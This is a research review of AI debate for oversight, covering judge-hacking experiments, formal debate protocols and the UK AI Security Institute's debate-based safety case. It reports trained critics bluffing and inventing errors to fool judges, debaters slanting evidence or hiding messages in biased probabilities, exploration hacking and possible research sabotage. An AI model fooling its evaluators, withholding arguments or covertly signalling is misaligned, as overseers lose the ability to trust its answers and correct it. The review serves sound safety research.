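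This experiment changed both the judge's weakness and its distance from the model, so it is unclear which matters more. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate them by training two very small models against different judges on school arithmetic, without a critic. When the smaller model was trained against one of the judges, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

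In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that the size of the lead is not what determines how long a judge holds out. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be less badly fooled in the end. But Wang had only twelve pairs of models and judges, too few to settle the question. In almost all of them the judge was at least as large as the model, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are far behind.

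### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad instructions by telling the generator to give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, and sometimes it wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator that never received it.

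In a harder version with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. If both players had followed their instructions, they would have worked together to get wrong answers accepted. The generator's accuracy still recovered, because the generator earned more reward by solving the problems. But the critic continued to invent errors that the judge believed.

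This is a mild test, as the researchers say. Training easily removes prompted behaviour that lowers the model's reward. A model with a goal of its own might avoid only the wrong answers that the judge would notice, or behave well until training ended. The generator also learned to ignore the instruction in plain RLAIF, so the recovery wasn't specific to debate.

### What the critic learned

Critics also learned to fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy collapsed. The positive results all come from runs that capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

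Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capitals, complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording, and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They often admitted that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end. After training, critics behaved the same way whether they were prompted to put the truth first or to make the strongest case against the solution.

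This happens because the critic earns 1 − r whether or not the solution is correct, so it loses reward by admitting that a solution is correct. The critic therefore has to take the false side whenever the generator is right, which nobody had to do in the 2018 game.

The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, provided the generator learns to be right. It compares the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, whose job is to make the best case regardless of the facts. After training, the team discards the critic's contributions and keeps only the generator's first answer. This aim is more modest than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped that honesty would be the best strategy for both players. The approach also leaves open whether a judge can recognise a real objection among invented ones when the subject is less clear-cut than mathematics.

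The length limit also has a drawback, since a critic with 50 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Teaching a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was also hard. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the generator fixed and rewarded the critic according to the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from. Elasky and colleagues had found with untrained models that a better-informed critic helps only if the judge treats its objection as something to check, and this experiment suggests that critics can't easily learn to make the judge do that.

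### Better answers, worse verdicts

In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on the harder problems in a standard set of competition mathematics. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They tested debates with one critique and longer debates in which the generator replied and the critic then made a final statement.

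The generator's accuracy rose in both versions and ended higher than without a critic, though lower than with training on the true answers. But in the longer version, the judge became much less reliable after the first 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution appeared correct and condemned it only in the final statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

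A generator can keep improving for a while after the judge has begun to fail, because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones only 0.05, so training continues to favour correct solutions. It stops doing so only when the judge rejects both equally often. A developer who looked only at the generator's accuracy would therefore not notice that the judge was getting worse.

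Wells and colleagues blamed the game's design, in which the critic has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. They suggested penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether such changes would solve the problem or lead critics to subtler tricks, as each new rule had in OpenAI's debates between people.

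The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because that judge was almost always right to begin with.

### Choosing critiques without training

Training is expensive, so a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied its effects more cheaply in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every combination. They could then imitate a better-trained generator by giving more weight to solutions that scored well, and a better-trained critic by giving more weight to critiques that lowered the score.

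The weights come from a simple procedure. Draw n solutions at random from a pool of N, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest score. The solution ranked k-th from the bottom then has probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being chosen. With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top solution's chance rises from 2% to about 18%. With unlimited draws, the generator would always pick the solution that does best against the critiques it faces, and the critic would always pick the most damaging critique.

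The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning turned off, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. The 28 problems were programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming tasks, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic fixed this, but making the critic stronger made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of task. Letting the generator reply improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, and strengthening the reply also made little difference.

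A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique usually added little. Critics may therefore help partly by making the judge's score less erratic.

One of the team's examples shows how selecting for persuasiveness can go wrong even when it seems to work. A program used a false formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. The weaker critique contained no case where the formula fails. The stronger one used a network with a centre connected to two outer points, for which the formula gives 6, and gave 4 as the correct value. The judge was completely convinced, and Gould and colleagues present this as a successful counterexample.

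The correct value is 5. The first step reaches one of the outer points. After that, every two steps take the walk through the centre to an outer point, which is the unvisited one half the time, so reaching the unvisited point takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its calculation was also wrong, and the judge did not notice. The same critique would have been just as convincing against a program that gave the correct answer of 5.

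### Why the results differ

Kenton's and Wells's teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Critics misled the judge in both experiments, but DeepMind contained the problem, most likely by limiting the length of critiques. Critics in the other experiment could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) at a time, and DeepMind's own critics also dominated when they had no limit. Giving the critic the last word can't be the main explanation for the difference, because DeepMind's critic also had the last word in its main experiment.

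The models and problems also differed. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had already mastered most of its problems before training, and think this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning. Some of the model's later improvement may have come from learning to work within that restriction. DeepMind's model still had much mathematics to learn. Its judge was also closer to it in ability and could reason at length, which probably made bluffing harder. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

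The disagreement with Gould and colleagues is more serious because it concerns whether the critic needs training at all. If an ordinary critic works just as well, developers could avoid most of the trouble with critics that learn to bluff, but the adversarial training that was supposed to let debate keep up with stronger models would add nothing. Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs, in which critics that did not learn during training gave results similar to or worse than RLAIF. They conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential, but they give no figures, and these critics may have differed from the trained ones in other ways.

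Both findings could be true. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions is a weak form of optimisation, and the generator may not have become good enough at fooling an ordinary critic for a better critic to make a difference. Gould and colleagues suggest this explanation. Their method also treats every problem separately, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on others, because the judge often has the same weakness across problems. Mathematical skill carries over less well because it is partly specific to the problem. DeepMind found signs of this difference when it trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, but the model that learned from the judge lost less of its reward.

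If that explanation is right, an ordinary critic should work early in training and fail later, once the generator has learned what the critic misses. The obvious test is to repeat DeepMind's experiment under the same length limit, with a fixed copy of the starting model as the critic throughout. Wells and colleagues said they particularly wanted to run this kind of comparison, and mentioned unpublished work by the Arcadia team in which the untrained critic might perform better.

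### Whether training finds the right strategy

Safety arguments based on debate rely on training to find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether it does in prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them. The players were copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, debating questions about long texts. They exploited weaknesses in the probability estimates or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

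Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, not just the small scale of the experiment. Their evidence can't establish that, because they updated the side that breaks up the claims only once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds, which gave it no more than twenty updates to learn a difficult game. The result does show that a reward designed to match the theory isn't enough by itself.

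The larger experiments have a different limitation, which is that nearly all of them used questions with checkable answers. Researchers need such questions to measure whether the judge is being fooled. In DeepMind's case, the judge also had to rule only on the final answer, which could be right even if the reasoning was flawed, so a judge who found a flaw might still have to solve the problem again. This is harder than the task debate was designed for, in which exposing a single false step is enough. But an honest player can defend its position more easily in mathematics than in most subjects. When the dispute is about whether a research plan is sensible, the judge has much less to check an insistent critic against.

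Kenton and colleagues want to move on to such tasks and suggest using a more powerful judge model, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. This would show whether the trained model was fooling the weaker judge, but not whether it had found a mistake that both judges make.

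## Theoretical answers to obfuscated arguments

The 2018 theorem avoids the obfuscated arguments problem only because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Since 2023, theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power still wins.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats human judgement in most of its protocols as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. Complexity theorists already knew how a single untrusted machine can convince a weak verifier of very hard claims. But their methods rewrite the computation as algebra, and nobody can do that with a person's opinion of a clause in a contract. The paper points out that the main theorems about single provers are false once the computation can consult an oracle. The 2018 result about two competing debaters still holds, which is the main theoretical reason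 for having two.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has two aims. The honest debater should do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge should consult people about a fixed number of points, however long the argument is. The liar may have unlimited computing power. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down every step.
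2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

If Alice has lied, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking every step, which takes about as long as the computation. Alice's extra computing power doesn't help her because each step is small enough for Bob to check. If Alice has told the truth, a lying Bob has no wrong step to name.

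A second version allows for people who disagree. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves one study out of her review because she thinks its methods are flawed. She has to state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This version needs a further assumption, because tiny errors in thousands of such probabilities can add up to a wrong conclusion. The assumption is that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some modest number K. The judge then has to collect a number of ratings proportional to K², regardless of the argument's length.

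That number is constant but not small. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge needs

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

ratings of the disputed step. A tighter proof would bring this down. But the protocol requires the judge to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's probability, which takes a lot of ratings in any case.

The protocol also requires Alice to write out her full argument in steps that people could check. Barnes and Christiano had objected to a similar idea in 2020, arguing that a model able to check every step would make the debate unnecessary. The 2023 paper answers this objection by having the debaters predict what people would say about each step. People only have to judge the disputed step, so training uses little human effort.

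Their other objection, that some arguments are too long to write down, still applies. The protocol is safe from obfuscated arguments because it excludes any argument long enough to need splitting. The paper leaves open whether some intermediate method could allow these longer arguments.

### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first published in June 2025, returns to splitting claims into parts, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to find the flawed part of Alice's argument. Here he only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice is penalized.

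1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This lets him say, for example, that exactly one of them is false but he doesn't know which.
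4. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies for the main claim.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to contest. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat for that subclaim, starting from the probability Bob gave it.
6. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In each round she receives

w × s × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The sign s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w is 1 in the last round and smaller in earlier ones, by a factor of ρ per round. Alice also receives a starting reward, with the smallest weight of all, if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

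In one example, the claim is that a drug works, which is true if at least two of three trials support it. All three do. With one split and ρ = 1.5, the weights are 4/9, 2/3 and 1. Alice answers yes. If Bob honestly says 100%, she receives 4/9 (about 0.44) and nothing afterwards.

Suppose Bob says 40% instead. This cuts Alice's starting reward to 0.18 on average. She says that 40% is too low and lists the three trials, which leaves Bob with two main options:

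- He can admit that all three trials support the drug. The draw then always comes out as yes, and Alice receives 2/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.40.
- He can stay consistent with his 40%. The least he can distort the trials is to say that all three support the drug with probability 40%, and that exactly two of them don't with probability 60%, each pair being equally likely. Each trial then has a 60% chance of supporting the drug. Alice gains nothing from the draw, but she contests any one trial, says that 60% is too low, and receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 when a person confirms that it supports the drug.

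In both cases Alice ends up with 0.58, so Bob would have done better to tell the truth.

In the false 100-step argument from 2020, one step is wrong and nobody can find it. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it 0%. He says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong, which gives every step a 99% chance of being true. The draw always includes a false step, so it is consistent with his 0% for the conclusion. Alice now has to contest a step. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" does no better. Bob can therefore admit that he can't find the flaw without giving Alice an expected gain, whereas in 2020 the same admission would have lost him the debate.

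### Stable and unstable arguments

But Bob can say the same thing about an honest argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but he assigns a probability of 0% to the conclusion and 99% to each step. His figures are consistent, and when a person confirms one of the steps, Alice gains only 0.01. With the weights used for the drug trials, Bob avoids losing 0.44 at the start by lying and loses 0.01 at the end.

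The theorem therefore needs a condition called stability. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a random set of answers in which each one, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P(z′ leads to the wrong conclusion) ≤ ρε.

If ρ is small, nobody can make the conclusion doubtful without casting serious doubt on at least one subclaim, and Alice can contest that doubt.

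| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| At least two of three trials support the drug, and all three do | 1.5 |
| Most papers in a large literature support a claim, and two-thirds do | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 do | 50 |
| All of 100 steps have to be true, and they are | 100 |

In the second example, overturning the majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the supporting ones. Someone who spreads the doubt evenly has to give each supporting paper a 25% chance of being wrong, and 1 divided by 0.25 is 4. In the third, discrediting any one of the 50 papers would overturn the conclusion, so a 2% doubt about each can be enough.

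One could accept the 100-step argument by setting ρ to 100, but the reward for a correct answer, 1/ρ^(d+1), would then be one ten-thousandth after one split and one ten-billionth after four. No training process could learn from a reward that small. Adding more evidence beneath each step doesn't help either, because the condition applies to every split, including the first.

### What the theorem guarantees

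Under the theorem, Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim and knows a stable way to split the problem. If she often answers wrongly, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can push her average reward below that level, by an amount roughly proportional to how often she is wrong. A developer could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

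The second half does not require stability. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. If the stability assumption fails, the method is therefore less useful, but a liar can't exploit the failure.

"Moderately more computation" needs qualification, because the bound on Bob's size grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims per split. The bound includes the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 1,536 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten. A vote over 99 papers could not be a single split under this bound, although such votes are the standard example of stability.

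The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It starts him with equal probabilities for everything and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Guan and Hou did not find such a Bob with their small models, though they had little chance of doing so.

The main theorem was also wrong as first published. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim conditional on the others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026. Several of the other results here are only months old and may still contain similar mistakes.

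### A simpler game with a stronger equilibrium

In October 2026 the same three theorists and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, do away with Bob's probabilities and the betting on them:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers have to imply her main claim.
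2. Bob calculates how sensitive the main claim is to mistakes in the subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to split it in turn.
4. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine trials support the drug, and says that six do. If the claim is false, at least two of those six answers must be false, so Bob has at least a one in three chance of picking a false one. Here ρ is 3. If every later split is equally stable, his chance of following false answers through four splits is at least 1/3⁴, or one in 81.

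A liar may therefore go uncaught in 80 debates out of 81, and Bob needs 371 repetitions to be 99% sure of catching the liar. This is much less work than checking all 6,561 subclaims at the bottom of the tree. But if a developer based the training reward on single debates, Alice would rarely be penalized for lying.

Barnes and Christiano observed in 2020 that random checks work when an argument fails only if many of its steps are false. Li and colleagues extend this to nested splits and to any way of combining evidence. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only use people's answers to questions, without access to how they reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find the flaw, even when an honest Bob helps the judge.

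The new game also has a stronger kind of equilibrium than prover-estimator debate, which relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the opponent's throw before choosing can always win, but no single throw beats every other. Similarly, Bob's estimates in the proof are tailored to one particular Alice, and he may need new ones whenever training changes her, so the 2025 paper recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice.

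In the 2026 game, Bob's instructions are the same whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy, one that is best against every opponent. This slightly overstates the result, since a Bob who knew where the flaw was would do better by going straight to it. They prove that a fixed rule guarantees Bob a minimum chance of catching any liar. This should make training easier, because neither player has to keep adapting to the other. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

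### Whether the second debater is needed

In this game, Bob solves an optimisation problem and rolls weighted dice. He doesn't have to know anything about drug trials, so an ordinary computer program could take his place when the splits are small. The judge would then not have to worry about a dishonest Bob, but would also get no benefit from a second expert.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally capable models and an incentive for one of them to be truthful, and that these may not exist in practice. They show that a single prover can convince the judge if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. In their most efficient version, the number of answers the judge has to check is proportional to 1/ε.

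Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of their condition. But the two results don't cover the same cases, because the single-prover method needs the whole procedure fixed in advance, while Alice can devise her splits as she goes.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers being right is unreliable. One can always rephrase a question or ask several people, which protects against careless answers but doesn't help an argument that needs all 100 of its steps.

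Earlier work had shown that no single-prover method can handle every such fragile computation, because the judge may have to check all the human answers. Doubly-efficient debate can handle them if Alice writes out every step, because Bob does the checking and the judge looks only at the step Bob names. A single prover may be enough for stable arguments, so the clearest proven advantage of an opponent is in arguments that are fragile but written out in full.

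### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, counted across the question and the transcript, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The debate itself can be any length.

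The number turns out to be tiny. Suppose a circuit with s logic gates can solve the problem. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and her values for its two inputs. This takes

log₂ s + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, no protocol can manage with fewer than about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that the 2018 game can decide.

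These judges never make mistakes, and checking a logic gate is much easier than deciding whether a study is flawed. The gap between 43 bits and 20 million ratings comes largely from allowing for noise in human judgements. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the bad gate. It removes the worry that judges would have to read too much, but it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

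### Correct verdicts from slanted evidence

Even if debate always reaches the right verdict, it may leave the judge with a wrong impression of something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But of the many ways to show this, the debater picks evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance, a claim that was not under debate and may be false.

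Holland and colleagues study a simplified version of this in doubly-efficient debate. Alice must state a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors, so she can raise all her figures slightly to signal one thing or lower them to signal another. A small enough shift hardly affects her chance of winning. But the hidden information in the transcript still grows with Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the transcript contains the whole message.

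With the published constants and K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400. Sending a single yes-or-no message would then take on the order of 2,400² steps, or nearly six million. Bob can make this harder by checking whether Alice's errors lean in one direction over many steps, but that gives the judge more work.

The leak in the theorem is small and consists of biased numbers. The bridge example is about the choice of evidence, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the same reasoning applies. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't discourage a debater from choosing the most slanted of several winning arguments. Bob could complain about the slant, but he gains nothing unless that changes the verdict.

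The theorems also barely address mistakes that most people share. The protocols treat the typical human answer as the truth, so a widespread bias carries over into the conclusion. For example, many AI companies plan to use scalable oversight to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and Irving says "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If the judges share that optimism, an honest debater who accurately predicts their answers will help them approve a bad scheme.

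### Whether computing power is the right measure

Lechner and colleagues expect AI systems to be ahead of people mainly in what they have learned, and they question whether the theorems measure the right thing. They argue that no real computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature.

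This is a good reason not to treat the 2018 PSPACE theorem as a forecast, but it is a weaker objection to the later protocols. Prover-estimator debate measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's, regardless of how she got her knowledge, so it can cover things she has learned. She still has to break that knowledge down into questions that people can answer, which may be impossible for much of what a model learns.

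Lechner and colleagues also ask whether debaters should be opponents. They construct a problem in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, even though each follows the best strategy by a standard measure, while two cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. But the cooperating debaters both have the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, which nobody can reward directly without knowing the right answers. Rewarding two models for reaching the same verdict instead brings back the danger Irving and colleagues saw in 2018, that the models might agree on a consistent set of lies.

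### What is left of the 2020 problem

In theory, the new protocols prevent a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. However, they also reject correct arguments that are unstable. They therefore narrow the problem but still depend on the assumption that correct arguments are stable.

How much this gives up depends on how many useful arguments are stable. The theoretical papers give examples but don't measure this. Most of the honest arguments in OpenAI's physics debates would probably fail the stability test.

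Short arguments are more likely to stay within a limit on ρ. An argument with four steps that must all be true has a ρ of 4, the same as the vote in which two-thirds of papers agree. In the debate about the two water pipes, the short argument from perpetual motion might therefore pass, while a long chain of reasoning about pressures would not. A limit on ρ thus makes the preference for simpler arguments part of the rules, and Barnes and colleagues had not wanted to leave that preference to judges.

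*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests, optimistically, that all the problems that matter may be either mathematical or scientific. Mathematical claims depend on every step of a proof, but a computer can check the proof. Scientific claims are stable because they rest on a lot of noisy evidence. A long chain of physical reasoning in ordinary language fits neither description, and many arguments about whether an AI system is safe wouldn't either. This matters because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute's outline of how one might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, assumes a solution to obfuscated arguments.

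Li and colleagues' lower bound limits what better rules can achieve for unstable arguments. They see two ways around it. A protocol might use Bob's own ability to solve the problems, which their game leaves out, or it might use knowledge of how people reach their judgements. They consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program's code, but think a weaker assumption might be enough.

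## How the UK AI Security Institute took up debate

Irving did much of his later work on debate inside the British government. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to join what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, where he started as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

He had not planned to keep working on debate when he moved to the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he saw the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, a view he now calls "a bad take". Soon after he arrived, the institute set up a team to work on safety cases, and debate became the subject of one of them.

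A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular use. In the simplest kind for AI, the developer shows that a model cannot do serious harm. In a second kind, the developer assumes that the model may be hostile and shows that monitoring and restrictions would contain it. UK AISI researchers had helped write sketches of both. Neither would be enough for a model that could do great harm and evade containment. The developer would have to argue that the model will not try to cause harm, and nobody had worked out such an argument in detail. The institute later split the safety case team into several teams, and in May 2025 its new alignment team published a first attempt at such an argument, based on debate.

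### Finding the gaps and handing them out

Hilton, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, described how the team meant to work:

1. Take a proposal for making AI systems safe and write the safety case that a developer would need in order to rely on it.
2. Mark every claim in the case that lacks evidence.
3. Restate these gaps as problems in existing fields, such as complexity theory or cognitive science.
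4. Find specialists in those fields who don't yet work on AI safety, and pay them to solve the problems.

The reasoning was that researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect others that matter as much. A safety case shows which results depend on each other and which ones researchers can pursue in parallel. Hilton and colleagues thought ten times as many theorists could work on the problems already identified.

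The institute's researchers started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide whatever its developers most needed to know, and because honesty is easier to define than good behaviour in general. They also wanted an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method produces the desired behaviour if it has enough data, time and computing power. They thought that experiments on present models might be weak evidence about much stronger ones, and that fully verifying a neural network mathematically might be impossible. Debate suited this plan because there were already theorems about what happens when both sides play well.

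The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner commented that he did not expect debate to work but thought the problems it led the team to would be useful anyway. Irving agreed that it was important that some of the results not depend on debate.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of work from the standpoint of established safety engineering. In older industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life, including to reduce hazards as they design it. AI researchers have mostly used the term for a justification that a developer writes once the system exists. This is a fair criticism of using such a document to approve a product, but it matters less for UK AISI's sketch, which was mainly meant to identify what researchers didn't know.

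### The research agent in the sketch

UK AISI's safety case sketch, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, is about an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. Developers send questions to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works there for perhaps twelve hours, on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model discusses research plans with the developers but cannot run code. Neither copy handles questions that depend on value judgements.

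The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Once the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a limit ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make this argument convincingly with 2025 techniques, and they left some of the spaces for evidence blank.

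### A game that rewards right answers

If the second claim is false, an agent can debate skilfully while giving wrong answers, and more training makes it better at lying. The developer can't test the claim by checking the agent's answers, since debate is meant for answers that people can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about the end of every branch. M would take far too long to run, but if debate gives almost the same answers as M, and M's answers are true, then debate's answers are true as well.

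The first of these conditions fails if obfuscated arguments can win. M would find the flaw because it checks every branch, but the debaters may miss it. To prevent this, the sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. Its proof has since appeared, and outside theorists have corrected it, so this premise has better support now than it did in May 2025, but only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence about how many research questions have such arguments, and the team calls for experiments on this in its agenda.

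M itself may also go wrong. A debater could use the same term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees one branch at a time won't notice. Debaters used this trick with "the iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates. OpenAI countered it with cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate doesn't include. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a later protocol would combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

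Like a physicist's intuition, an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail may be right but hard to defend step by step. A commenter on the sketch thought the most important questions would be like this, such as whether releasing the next AI system would be good for the world. Answering that requires forecasting a very complicated future, and it is hard to see how a debate could come close to proving such a forecast. Limiting the agent to technical research avoids the worst cases, though deciding which research to do also involves some forecasting.

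### Training that finds the best play

Even a perfect debate game doesn't help if the models don't learn to play it well. The first claim has three parts: good players must be possible with realistic computing power, training must converge, and the result must be close to the best play available.

A theorem can establish the first part, and the theorem for prover-estimator debate does so if the estimator needs an acceptable amount of compute. Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns from further training, together with answers that look roughly reasonable, as evidence for the second. The third has very little support. They cite a result that computers can quickly solve a related class of games, but it applies only to games small enough to write out as a table, and a debate between language models is too large for that.

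Experiments since then show why the third part is difficult. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, accuracy under debate training levelled off below what the same model reached when trained on the true answers, and the researchers cannot explain why. A developer who saw only the plateau might have concluded that the models had found the best strategy. One commenter on the sketch raised the opposite difficulty, that debaters may keep improving slightly for as long as they train, so the developer never knows when they are good enough.

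Buhl and colleagues worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it. If both debaters do this, the judge never hears the objection and the game rewards the wrong answer. The developer needs evidence that neither model is passing up a large reward, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee.

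Nobody knows how to get one. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debate had not missed good attacks. But Bob is a copy of the same model and may hold back the same attacks during the extra training. Another suggestion is to take many samples from a weaker, trusted model and see how much reward the best of them earn. The team expected to need methods for looking inside the model as well.

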